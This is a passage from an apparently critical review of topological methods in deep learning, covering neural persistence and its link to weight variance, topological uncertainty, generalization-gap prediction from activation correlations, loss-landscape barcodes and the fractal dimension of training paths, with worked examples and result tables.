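The link with variance was also strong in deep networks. Girrbach and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of 72 combinations of architecture and data set, and the log-variance explained between 93 and 99.9 percent of the variation in neural persistence. Variance alone does not predict the score across different architectures, partly because matrix size also affects the score.

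### Variance as a stopping rule

If neural persistence mostly reflects variance, variance should work equally well in the original applications. Girrbach and colleagues found that variance separated MNIST networks trained with dropout, batch normalization or neither much as neural persistence did. They found no clear separation with either measure on Fashion-MNIST, so they suspect that the original result is specific to MNIST.

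They also used variance for early stopping. Training stopped 1.3 to 2.3 epochs later than with neural persistence, depending on the data set, and accuracy was at most 0.02 percentage points higher. The two rules are equivalent for practical purposes, but variance takes less computation.

Girrbach and colleagues could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even after contacting Rieck and colleagues and using their code. In their experiments, stopping based on neural persistence ended training 0.9 epochs earlier than stopping based on validation error on EMNIST, but 0.7 epochs later on Fashion-MNIST and 1.8 epochs later on MNIST. They suspect that the networks were trained differently. The learning rate is one possible cause. Girrbach and colleagues give it as 0.003 and describe this as the original setting, but Rieck and colleagues list 0.0003 for the same optimiser. If the discrepancy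 is not a misprint, the weights in the repeated experiments could have settled at quite different times than in the original ones.

### Activation graphs and topological uncertainty

The weights of a trained network are the same for every input, so a score based only on weights cannot show whether a particular input is unusual. Activation graphs, which Gebhart and Schrater used to detect adversarial images, depend on the input. The edge from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ has weight $|W_{ij}x_i|$, where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, so the edge weight is zero when neuron $i$ is inactive, however large $W_{ij}$ is.

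Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, used activation graphs to detect inputs unlike the training data. For every input and every layer, they build a maximum spanning tree of the activation graph and sort its edge weights into a list. They average these lists over the training examples of each class. The topological uncertainty of a new input is the distance between its lists and the average lists for its predicted class, averaged over the layers. With sorted lists $w$ and $w'$ of $N$ weights, the distance for one layer is

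$$\mathrm{Dist}(w,w') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-w'_i)^2}$$

Every list for a given layer has the same length, so comparing two lists avoids the search for the best pairing that general barcodes require. Sorting also discards which neurons the edges connect, so two inputs that activate completely different neurons can have identical lists. The method therefore mainly compares signal strength.

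Lacombe and colleagues compared topological uncertainty with the network's confidence, the highest class probability in its output. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is rated as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50 percent. For networks trained on graphs of molecules, topological uncertainty scored 99.8 to 100 percent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 95 percent when the unfamiliar inputs were MNIST digits, 66 percent when they were house numbers from SVHN, and 57 percent when they were photographs of textures. Confidence did worse in every case, scoring 58, 28 and 33 percent on these three image tasks.

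Confidence performed poorly because it often ranked inputs in the wrong order. In three of the four molecule experiments, its AUC was below 2 percent, which means the networks were nearly always more confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. Treating high confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity would have given an AUC above 98 percent. The same reversal would have given 72 percent on SVHN and 67 percent on textures, better than topological uncertainty. This rule is reliable only if the direction is known in advance, but it shows that a very simple number can contain the same information.

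Differences in topological uncertainty may also come from the size of the activations. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling an input doubles every activation and the weight of every tree edge, so topological uncertainty can rise sharply while the predicted class stays the same. The average size of the activations in each layer would therefore be a better baseline than confidence.

Lacombe and colleagues also repeated the model-selection experiment of Ramamurthy and colleagues, using 45 networks that each distinguish two classes. On MNIST, the five networks with the lowest topological uncertainty on new, unlabelled data were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference was 12.6 points. Choosing by confidence instead gave differences of 6.6 and 4.7 points.

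### Deep graph persistence

Girrbach and colleagues proposed deep graph persistence, a replacement for neural persistence that follows connections through the whole network. It first standardises each layer by subtracting the mean of the layer's weights and dividing by their standard deviation. It then takes absolute values and divides them by the largest value in the network, as before.

The next step finds the best path from each input $a$ to each output $b$. A path is only as strong as its weakest edge:

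$$S_{ab} = \max_{\text{paths from } a \text{ to } b}\ \min_{\text{edges on the path}} w$$

For example, a path with edges 0.9 and 0.3 has strength 0.3, and a path with edges 0.5 and 0.4 has strength 0.4. If these are the only two paths, the entry is 0.4. The result is a single matrix with a row for every input and a column for every output, regardless of the number of hidden layers. Deep graph persistence is the neural persistence of this matrix.

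As intended, the new score did not change consistently with the variance of the weights during training. But as a stopping rule, it performed about the same as neural persistence and variance. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether anyone can judge generalization from the weights alone.

They had more success with activation graphs. They replaced the weights with $|W_{ij}x_i|$, which gives a version of deep graph persistence for each input, and used it to detect corrupted images. They compared batches of up to 200 images with clean batches and tested whether features such as the distances to the class averages had the same distribution in both. The comparison included topological uncertainty and the network's class probabilities.

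Deep graph persistence detected more corrupted batches than topological uncertainty in most cases, including 10 of 12 combinations of data set and corruption with 100 images per batch. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, for instance, it detected 51 percent of the corrupted batches, compared with 31 percent for topological uncertainty and 19 percent for class probabilities. Both topological methods had false alarm rates below 2.5 percent. Deep graph persistence was worse than the other methods at detecting subtler changes such as rotation and zoom.

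It differs from topological uncertainty in standardising the layers and using paths through the whole network. Girrbach and colleagues tested these two changes separately on MNIST. The table shows the percentage of corrupted batches detected, with 100 images per batch. Pixel dropout turns random pixels black.

| Method | Blur | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Pixel dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
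| Class probabilities | 7 | 65 | 48 | 67 |
| Topological uncertainty | 12 | 37 | 21 | 62 |
| Topological uncertainty, standardised | 18 | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Deep graph persistence, not standardised | 11 | 68 | 50 | 56 |
| Deep graph persistence | 20 | 79 | 65 | 58 |

Standardising the layers alone gives most of the improvement in detecting noise, and adding the paths gives another 4 to 7 percentage points. The paths also help considerably without standardisation, so the two changes seem to correct largely the same weakness. Without either change, topological uncertainty is worse at detecting noise than the plain class probabilities.

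### Pruning and overfitting

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing weights or neurons. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Balwani and Krzyston (2022) used neural persistence to derive bounds on how many units pruning can remove. The two might be related because a layer's neural persistence depends only on the weights in its spanning tree. A layer with 650 inputs and 650 outputs has 422,500 weights, but its tree has only 1,299 edges. Setting all the other weights to zero would leave the neural persistence unchanged but very likely destroy the network's accuracy, so preserving the score does not guarantee that a pruned network still works.

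Watanabe and Yamana (2021, 2022) tried to detect overfitting from weights alone. They used parts of the graph that span two layers, so their method can capture how connections in neighbouring layers combine, which neural persistence ignores. Ballester and colleagues describe related work in which the same two researchers computed barcodes from the relevance of paths between neurons and linked them to the difficulty of the task. Shuffling the weights would be a useful test of these measures too, showing whether they depend on combinations of connections or only on the distribution of the weights.

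### Recent work with simpler baselines

Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, cites the variance critique and compares topology with ordinary measurements. He treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights, so he computed Vietoris–Rips barcodes instead of neural persistence. He trained 15 networks on Fashion-MNIST, five with correct labels, five with randomly shuffled labels and five with labels reshuffled every epoch.

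In the third layer, the H1 bars had a greater total length with correct labels than with random labels in all five matched pairs, for each kind of random label. Gogulapati scaled every neuron's weight vector to the same length for this measurement, so differences in overall weight size cannot explain the result. With only five pairs, even a perfectly consistent result has a p-value of 0.0625 in the test he used, which is not statistically significant.

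He then tried to predict the type of labels from measurements in the first five epochs. Accuracy was 60.0 percent with topological features, 66.7 percent with conventional ones such as weight norms, distances, singular values and training loss, and 60.0 percent with both together. With 15 networks, the difference amounts to one network. A classifier that identified every network with correct labels and guessed between the other two types would also be expected to reach 66.7 percent. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that topology adds anything, but it is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

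Few or no studies seem to have examined the neural persistence of transformer weights. Recent papers on transformers apply similar tools to attention matrices, which record how strongly each word in a text draws on the others. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (2026) summarises the spanning-tree edges of each attention matrix with ten statistics, including their mean and standard deviation. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) cites Rieck and colleagues but treats each attention matrix as one point in a cloud. Neither calculation shows whether the variance critique applies to a transformer's weights. Girrbach and colleagues' shuffling test could check this for any model with public weights, since it requires no data or further training.

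## Predicting generalization from correlated activations

Girrbach and colleagues were unsure whether anyone can judge from a network's weights how well it handles new data. Other researchers have tried to judge this from activations, by measuring which neurons respond to the same inputs. They want to predict the generalization gap, the error rate on test data minus the error rate on training data. A network that misclassifies 2 percent of its training images and 20 percent of test images has a gap of 18 percentage points.

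Engineers usually measure the generalization gap by testing the network on labelled data it has never seen. This requires extra labelled data, and the result becomes too optimistic if they keep adjusting a network until it does well on the same test set. Training accuracy alone is a poor guide to test accuracy. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) reports that two networks with the same architecture can both classify all their training data correctly and still differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

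### From correlations to a predicted gap

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, predict the gap in five steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the activation of every neuron for every input. In a convolutional layer, each filter counts as one neuron, and its activation is the filter's average output.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation between every two neurons. It is 1 if their activations always rise and fall together along a straight line, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
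3. Treat each neuron as a point, with strongly correlated neurons close together, and compute the H1 barcode of the resulting point cloud.
4. Reduce the barcode to two numbers, the average lifetime λ and the average midlife μ of its bars.
5. Convert these numbers into a predicted gap with a linear function.

For $C$ loops with births $b_i$ and deaths $d_i$, the formulas are

$$\lambda=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}(d_i-b_i),\qquad \mu=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{b_i+d_i}{2},\qquad \text{predicted gap}=c_1\lambda+c_2\mu+c_3$$

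Subtracting the predicted gap from the training accuracy gives an estimate of the test accuracy. This method needs only the trained network and its training data, whereas bounds based on the path of the weights during training require a record of that path.

The distance between two neurons is usually defined as $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between their activations. Suppose four neurons form a ring in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and opposite neurons have a correlation of 0.1. The sides of the ring enter at threshold 0.5 and the diagonals at 0.9, so the loop has a lifetime of 0.4 and a midlife of 0.7. The neurons can belong to different layers and need not be connected.

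### How accurate were the predictions?

Corneanu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task:

- **Object recognition:** CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a part of ImageNet with 200 classes. The networks were AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-18 and three small convolutional networks.
- **Facial movements:** three collections of face images, with VGG16 and ResNet-18.
- **Segmentation**, which means assigning every pixel to a class: Pascal-VOC and Cityscapes, with networks built on VGG16 and ResNet-18.

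They trained networks on 30, 50 or 100 percent of the training data to produce a wide range of gaps. They left out networks that scored below 50 percent and some with extreme gaps. On average, the correlation with the gap was −0.76 for lifetime and 0.82 for midlife.

To measure the prediction error, they fitted the linear function to all the trained networks except one and predicted the test performance of that one. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

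| Task | Lifetime only | Midlife only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 11.9 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Facial movements | 6.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Segmentation | 5.4 | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The paper gives an average of 3.83 for facial movements with midlife only. This must be a mistake, because the two values it averages are 4.02 and 5.78. The table uses their actual mean.

Corneanu and colleagues greatly overstate the accuracy of these predictions when they describe it as equal to that of a labelled test set. The predictions are off by about 8.5 points on average. If a network's true accuracy is 80 percent, an estimate from only 14 labelled test images would have about the same average error, while an estimate from 1,000 images would typically be off by about one point.

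The method also doesn't remove the need for test sets. Predicting a new network's gap requires no test data for that network, but the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ have to come from other networks whose test errors are known. In the experiment above, these included networks trained and tested on the same data set as the network left out. Corneanu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate whenever test performance stopped improving, so training used some test data too.

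Leaving out a whole data set is a harder and more realistic test. For the four object-recognition networks, the average error rose from 7.2 to 10.5 points. The error was largest for the small network with four convolutional layers, at 22.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 21.8 on ImageNet. For facial movements, the errors ranged from 3.1 to 7.5 points, about the same as before. The linear function therefore transferred well between face data sets, but much less reliably between house numbers, small photographs and ImageNet.

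Corneanu and colleagues did not fit the function on some architectures and test it on another. There is little reason to expect the same constants to work across architectures, since the number of neurons affects the lengths of the bars. Anyone with a new architecture would probably have to train and test a set of similar networks first.

### Sampling 3,000 neurons

The original method becomes too slow for networks with many neurons. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the original paper, therefore uses 2,000 training inputs and 3,000 neurons at a time. Even 3,000 neurons have about 4.5 billion possible triangles. A fixed sample size also makes average bar lengths easier to compare between networks.

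They choose neurons by an importance score, which is the number of inputs for which a neuron has the largest activation in the whole network. A neuron's chance of selection is proportional to its score, except that neurons with a score of zero share the same small chance as a neuron with a score of 1. Each input adds to the score of only one neuron, so no more than 2,000 neurons can have a positive score, and at least 1,000 neurons in every sample have a score of zero. They draw 20 samples per network and combine the results.

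The score favours layers with large activations. Doubling a layer's activations and halving its outgoing weights leaves a ReLU network's output and every correlation unchanged, but it can change which neurons are sampled. This selection could explain part of the difference between two networks' barcodes.

Ballester and colleagues tried eleven sets of summaries of the H0 and H1 barcodes. The best were the averages and standard deviations of the births and deaths, sometimes with their squares added. Persistent entropy and the lengths of the ten longest bars did worse. They conclude that even the short bars were useful for predicting the generalization gap.

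### Results beside the competition's winners

The networks came from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Contestants submitted programs that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number meant to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. All the networks had a training accuracy close to 100 percent or had reached a fixed training loss. Ranking them by gap is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) notes.

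Ballester and colleagues used two of the eight tasks. Task 1 has 96 networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10. Task 2 has 54 networks with a different convolutional design, network in network, trained on SVHN. They split the networks of each task into two halves five times, each time fitting a linear regression on each half and testing it on the other. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average gap, and negative for anything worse.

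They compared barcodes with the measures of the three winning teams. Interpex measured how well a network's activations separate the classes, Always Generalize measured accuracy on altered training images, and BrAIn used graphs of the activations. The table also includes competition scores from *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) for the winners and for that paper's own method. This method trains an image generator on the training data and uses the network's accuracy on the generated images to estimate its test accuracy. A dash means neither paper reports the value.

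| Method | R², Task 1 | R², Task 2 | Competition score, Task 1 | Competition score, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Interpex | −0.05 | 0.95 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Always Generalize | 0.97 | 0.89 | 52.6 | 20.6 |
| BrAIn | 0.45 | 0.72 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Generated images | – | – | 62.6 | 34.7 |

Barcodes had the second-highest R² on both tasks. On Task 1, they were far behind Always Generalize and not significantly better than BrAIn. On Task 2, they were not significantly different from Interpex.

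However, the comparison is biased towards barcodes. Ballester and colleagues chose the best of 33 combinations of summaries and dimensions separately for each task, using the same test scores they report. The best combination on Task 2 scored only 0.37 on Task 1, below BrAIn. The best combination on Task 1 uses a dozen informative numbers per network in a regression fitted to only 48 networks, whereas each rival regression used a single measure. The competition's organisers chose the winners by their scores on four other tasks, whose networks the contestants could not see, and Ballester and colleagues did not test barcodes on those tasks.

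All of these networks are convolutional image classifiers. In a transformer that processes text, a neuron has a separate activation for every word or word fragment, so one would first have to decide whether to compute correlations over words or over whole texts.

### Are the barcodes just recognising depth?

The competition scored each method by how much information its ranking of each pair of networks gives about which one has the larger generalization gap, rather than by R². The organisers computed this score among networks that share settings such as depth or batch size, and kept the lowest result over the different choices of settings. Jiang and colleagues did this because a setting such as depth can influence both the gap and the measure meant to predict it. With this score, a method that only detected a network's depth would get close to zero.

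R² has no such safeguard, and the two criteria can give very different results. On Task 1, Interpex had a worse R² than guessing the average would, but its competition score was four times BrAIn's. This can happen when a measure ranks networks of equal depth fairly well but no single line fits networks of all depths.

When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the average death of the bars, the networks clustered neatly by number of convolutional layers. In Task 2, the gap rose with the average H0 death across all 54 networks but fell with it among networks of the same depth. A regression on average death alone would therefore show the reverse of the relationship within each cluster.

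An R² of 0.93 could therefore come largely from depth, which is known from the architecture without computing a barcode. Ballester and colleagues did not report how well depth alone predicts the gap. The obvious baseline would predict each network's gap as the average gap of the other networks with the same number of layers. Computing the official competition score for the barcode summaries would also help test whether they add information beyond depth.

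Within clusters of networks of the same depth, later deaths and a smaller spread of deaths went with a smaller generalization gap. Late deaths indicate weak correlations, which Ballester and colleagues interpret as a sign that the neurons have learned more varied features. Their survey describes a similar finding from a 2019 study in which Corneanu's group trained LeNet, a small image network. The peaks of its Betti curves moved to higher thresholds as the network learned and back to lower ones once it began to overfit.

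The 2020 paper reports the opposite, with loops forming at smaller thresholds in networks that overfit less. The definition of distance may explain the difference. The paper describes connecting strongly correlated neurons, but its formula uses the correlation itself as the distance, which would connect the least correlated neurons first. If the calculations followed the formula, a small threshold would mean weak correlation and the studies would agree. Combining several data sets in one regression could also have reversed the trend, as combining depths did in Task 2. The code for the 2020 paper is public, so readers should be able to check which distance it used.

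### What the barcode adds to the correlations

Every birth and death in these barcodes equals $1-|r|$ for some pair of neurons. The average H0 death is therefore 1 minus the average $|r|$ in the minimum spanning tree. With 3,000 neurons, the tree contains 2,999 of about 4.5 million correlations, including each neuron's strongest correlation.

The arrangement of the correlations can matter too, as it can for weights. For example, suppose that three of the six pairwise correlations among four neurons are 0.5 and the other three are 0. If the three correlated pairs form a chain, the H0 deaths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If they form a triangle, the fourth neuron is uncorrelated with the others and the deaths are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean correlation is 0.25 in both cases, so the barcode contains information that the mean lacks.

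Neither Corneanu and colleagues nor Ballester and colleagues tested whether this information helps to predict the gap. The success of plain averages and standard deviations makes a simple explanation plausible. A fair baseline would use the mean and standard deviation of all the correlations, together with the average of each neuron's strongest correlation, in the same regression and on the same halves of the data. If it predicted the gap as well as the barcodes, there would be no reason to compute loops.

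The same baseline would be useful for detecting trojaned networks, which an attacker has trained to misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger. The survey describes work by Zheng and colleagues (2021), who compared 70 clean and 70 trojaned copies of ResNet-18 using barcodes of correlated activations. The average H0 death was significantly lower in the trojaned networks, so the correlations in their spanning trees were stronger. Loops in the trojaned networks also included links between early and late layers that were absent from the clean networks. A direct count of strong correlations between distant layers might show the same difference.

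Another test is to shuffle the correlations among the pairs of neurons, as Girrbach and colleagues did with weights, then recompute the barcode summaries and refit the regression. If the shuffled barcodes predict the gap equally well, the arrangement of the correlations adds nothing to the prediction. *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations* (2015) uses such shuffles on recordings from real neurons, comparing the Betti curves and bar lengths of an 88-by-88 correlation matrix with those of shuffled versions.

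The useful comparison is how well the real and shuffled barcodes each predict the generalization gap. A difference between the barcodes would not be enough, because real correlations constrain one another. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Shuffling breaks these constraints, so the barcodes will usually differ even if the arrangement of correlations has nothing to do with generalization.

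The nearest thing to a test of mean correlation is a training experiment in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), which penalised networks for having correlated neurons. Two of the penalties used only the correlations in the spanning tree, and a third used the mean of all correlations. Averaged over eight networks trained on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 69.2 and 69.5 percent with the tree penalties, 68.2 percent with the mean penalty and 67.9 percent with no penalty. Across these eight networks and three trained on MNIST, one tree penalty was significantly better than the mean penalty (p = 0.036) and the other was not (p = 0.159).

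This suggests that the strongest correlations matter more than the average one, although a penalty that improves training may not predict the generalization gap well. It is also weak evidence for topology, because the tree may have helped only by picking out strong correlations. Penalizing each neuron's strongest correlation would have much the same effect without a tree, but the comparison did not include such a penalty.

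## The topology of loss landscapes and training paths

A network's loss measures how badly the network fits its training data, and it depends on all the weights. If a network had only two weights, its loss landscape would be a hilly surface, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Training moves the network downhill across this surface. Predicting the generalization gap from correlated activations requires only the trained network, but other researchers have studied the landscape around the trained network and the path training took to reach it.

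### Valleys and passes as bars

For a loss landscape, the filtration uses height (the loss) instead of distance. The sublevel set at threshold $c$ contains every weight setting with a loss of $c$ or less, like the part of a terrain under water when the water level is $c$. As $c$ rises, a new piece appears at each local minimum, and two pieces merge when the water reaches a pass between them. The piece with the higher minimum then dies, and its H0 bar runs from the loss at that minimum to the loss at the pass.

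Suppose a landscape with one weight has three minima, A, B and C, from left to right, with losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The pass between A and B is at 0.9 and the pass between B and C is at 0.6.

| Threshold | Event | Finished bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Pieces appear at A, C and B | none |
| 0.6 | B's piece merges with C's | B: 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | C's piece merges with A's | C: 0.2 to 0.9 |

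A's bar never ends, and C's ends at the pass between A and B, because the only way from C to a deeper minimum is through B. A bar's length is the climb needed to reach a deeper minimum, which is 0.2 from B and 0.7 from C. A merge tree also records which pieces merged, in this case B with C first and then both with A.

For computation, a graph approximates the landscape by connecting sampled weight settings to their neighbours. An edge enters the graph once the losses at both ends are below the threshold, so the edge weight is the larger of the two losses. The bars again end at the weights of edges in a minimum spanning tree, but they now begin at different loss values.

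Bars have an advantage over curvature, the usual measure of a minimum's shape, because they don't change when one ReLU layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down to compensate. This rescaling changes the curvature, but not the network's output or the heights of minima and passes.

### Barcodes of very small networks

In *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019) computed these bars for networks with one to three hidden layers of two or three neurons. Each network had to reproduce a curve made of four sine and cosine waves. The algorithm samples weight settings from a box, links each to its neighbours and adds them in order of increasing loss.

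The loss reached 200 or more within the box, but all the passes were below 1. The upper ends of the bars lay between 0.55 and 0.65 for one hidden layer of two neurons, between 0.35 and 0.45 for two such layers, and between 0.1 and 0.3 for three. Barannikov and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot get stuck at a high loss and that paths of low loss connect the minima.

The low passes follow almost entirely from the task. A network whose output weights are all zero outputs zero everywhere, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.73 on this curve. If the output weights at any minimum shrink steadily to zero, the squared error along the way is convex, so it never exceeds the larger of its two end values. No minimum can therefore be above 0.73, and any two can be connected through the zero network without going higher. This argument ignores a small penalty on large weights and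 assumes that the last layer has no activation function, as is usual for such tasks.

That argument does not explain why the bars fall with depth. The three networks also differ in size, with 4, 8 and 12 weights, not counting any offsets, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size. A larger network can fit the curve better, which lowers its minima and may also lower the passes.

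Sampling is another limitation. Barannikov and colleagues tested the algorithm with up to 15 dimensions and 100 million points. In 15 dimensions, 100 million points amount to a grid with only 3.4 points along each side, which can easily miss a narrow valley or pass.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

The whole loss landscape of a network with millions of weights is too large to sample, but a single path can give an upper bound on the length of a minimum's bar. If a path from one minimum to a deeper one never exceeds a loss of $m$, the first minimum's bar must end at or below $m$. Barannikov and colleagues propose starting with any such path and using gradient descent to move it toward lower loss.

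In 2018 work on mode connectivity, Garipov and colleagues connected separately trained image networks by simple curves along which the loss stayed nearly as low as at the ends, although it rose sharply along the straight line between them. In barcode terms, minima that appear to lie in separate valleys merge at a low loss threshold.

Nguyen proved in 2019 that every sublevel set of the loss is connected if the network is wide enough and its activation function meets certain conditions. Ballester and colleagues note that leaky ReLU meets them. The H0 barcode for such a network is a single infinite bar, with no separate components left to measure.

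Counting minima is also misleading because swapping hidden neurons within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't affect the output. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons generally has 36 equivalent copies of each minimum, one for every way of ordering the neurons within their layers.

### What a two-dimensional slice can show

For larger networks, researchers usually examine a flat slice through the trained weights $\theta$. They choose two directions $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ and compute the loss on a grid:

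$$f(a,b)=L(\theta+a\,\delta_1+b\,\delta_2)$$

In *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024) sliced the loss landscape along random directions and along the two directions in which the loss curves most. They computed merge trees and H0 barcodes for the slices, then counted the saddle points and averaged the bar lengths.

One experiment compared ResNet-20 with and without residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Both versions were trained on CIFAR-10 from four random starting points, and their average accuracy was 92 percent with the connections and 90 percent without. In the plotted example, the loss landscape of the network with residual connections had one minimum and no saddle points, while that of the network without them had a heavily branched merge tree. A few extreme values hid this branching structure in an ordinary plot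 of the loss. The merge tree showed it without any adjustment, though clipping the extreme values also made it visible.

In another experiment, networks learned to solve an equation for a pattern moving at a constant speed. They began to fail at a speed of about 7. The number of saddle points, average bar length, curvature and prediction error all tended to increase with speed, but the experiment used only one random starting point.

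The average bar length is hard to interpret because, in these experiments, it was lower for the worse image networks but higher for the worse equation solvers. This may be due to how some programs handle a slice with a single minimum, which has no finite bar. They pair the lowest minimum with the highest point in the slice, so the average equals the full range of the loss. Adding small valleys then lowers the average even though the landscape is rougher.

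A more basic problem is that a slice can show barriers that the full landscape doesn't have. Take the loss

$$L(x,y)=(x^2+y^2-1)^2$$

Along the line $y=0$, a loss function of two variables can have minima at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ with a barrier of height 1 between them, even though a circle of zero loss in the plane connects the two minima and avoids the barrier. A slice of a loss landscape can therefore prove that two networks are connected below some loss, but it can't prove that they are separated. It can also miss minima that lie outside it, and at a minimum within the slice, the loss may still decrease in a direction that leaves the slice.

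Using more directions helps somewhat. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (2024) notes that merge trees work in any number of dimensions, and Xie and colleagues suggest using the 3 to 10 directions of greatest curvature. *LossLens* (2024) displays merge trees alongside tests of mode connectivity, which can search for paths outside the slice. Horoi and colleagues (2022) avoided flat slices by repeatedly moving a trained network away from its minimum, retraining it and analysing the resulting paths.

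### The dimension of a training path

Training visits only a small part of weight space, which may help explain why networks with more weights than training examples can still generalize. For one weight setting chosen in advance, the training loss is a good estimate of the loss on new data if there are many examples. With $N$ settings, it is more likely that one has a low training loss by chance, and the bound on the estimate's error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log N)/n}$ for $n$ examples.

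Nearby weight settings have similar losses, so it is enough to cover the path with small balls and count them. Covering a set of dimension $d$ takes about $N = (1/\delta)^d$ balls of radius $\delta$, so $\log N$ is about $d\log(1/\delta)$. The guarantee then depends on the dimension of the path instead of the number of weights. A smooth curve has dimension 1, while a very jagged path can have a higher one. Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a liquid, has dimension 2 in any space of at least two dimensions.

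Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, estimate this dimension from H0 bars. For a finite set $W$ of visited weight settings with minimum spanning tree $T$, they define

$$E_\alpha(W)=\sum_{e\in T}|e|^\alpha$$

where $|e|$ is the length of an edge and therefore of an H0 bar. The persistent-homology dimension of a path is the smallest exponent $\alpha$ above which $E_\alpha$ stays below a fixed limit for all finite samples of the path. Earlier theorems show that this equals the box dimension, the $d$ in the covering argument.

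In practice, researchers take samples of increasing size, plot the logarithm of the total bar length $E_1$ against the logarithm of the number of points, and fit a line. If its slope is $m$, the estimated dimension is $1/(1-m)$. Evenly spaced points on a segment of length 1 always have a total bar length of 1, so the slope is 0 and the dimension is 1. A 10-by-10 grid in a unit square has a total of 11, and a 100-by-100 grid has a total of 101. These totals give a slope of 0.48 and a dimension of 1.93, close to the true value of 2. Enlarging the square changes the totals but not the slope.

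### The bound and the first correlations

Birdal and colleagues prove that, for large enough $n$ and with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}|\hat R(w)-R(w)|\le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_{\mathrm{PH}}\mathcal W+1)\log^2(nL^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}$$

The left side is the largest difference between training loss $\hat R$ and expected loss on new data $R$ anywhere on the path $\mathcal W$. The loss never exceeds $B$, and $L$ limits how fast it changes with the weights. $M$ limits how strongly the path depends on the particular training examples. With 50,000 examples and $B=L=1$, the dimension term alone gives a bound of 0.17 for dimension 2 and 0.22 for dimension 4. $M$ is unknown and could make the bound much larger.

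In experiments on several image networks, those with lower estimated dimensions over the last 200 to 1,000 training steps generally had smaller generalization gaps. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the Kendall correlation between dimension and gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Adding the dimension of the last 50 steps to the training loss raised the test accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains when ordinary training worked poorly.

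These estimates don't quite match the theorem, because a real training run visits finitely many points and any finite set has dimension 0. The fitted slope instead describes how the points are spaced over a limited range of sample sizes.

### Learning rate, bad starting points and width

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested fractal dimension on networks trained with six learning rates and six batch sizes. After each network converged, they recorded another 5,000 training steps. They used both the Euclidean distance between weights and a loss-based distance proposed by Dupuis and colleagues in 2023. The loss-based distance is the average difference between the losses two weight settings give on the same training example.

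The table shows Spearman rank correlations with the generalization gap. FCN-5 and FCN-7 are fully connected networks with five and seven layers. The norm is the length of the final weight vector.

| Network and data | Dimension, Euclidean | Dimension, loss-based | Norm | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-5, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| FCN-7, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
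| FCN-5, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| FCN-7, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The norm had a stronger correlation than either dimension in every row, and it needs only the final weights. The sign of its correlation differs between house prices and images, so using the norm would require knowing which sign to expect. For the image networks, the ratio of two training settings, which is known before training starts, also did better than the dimensions.

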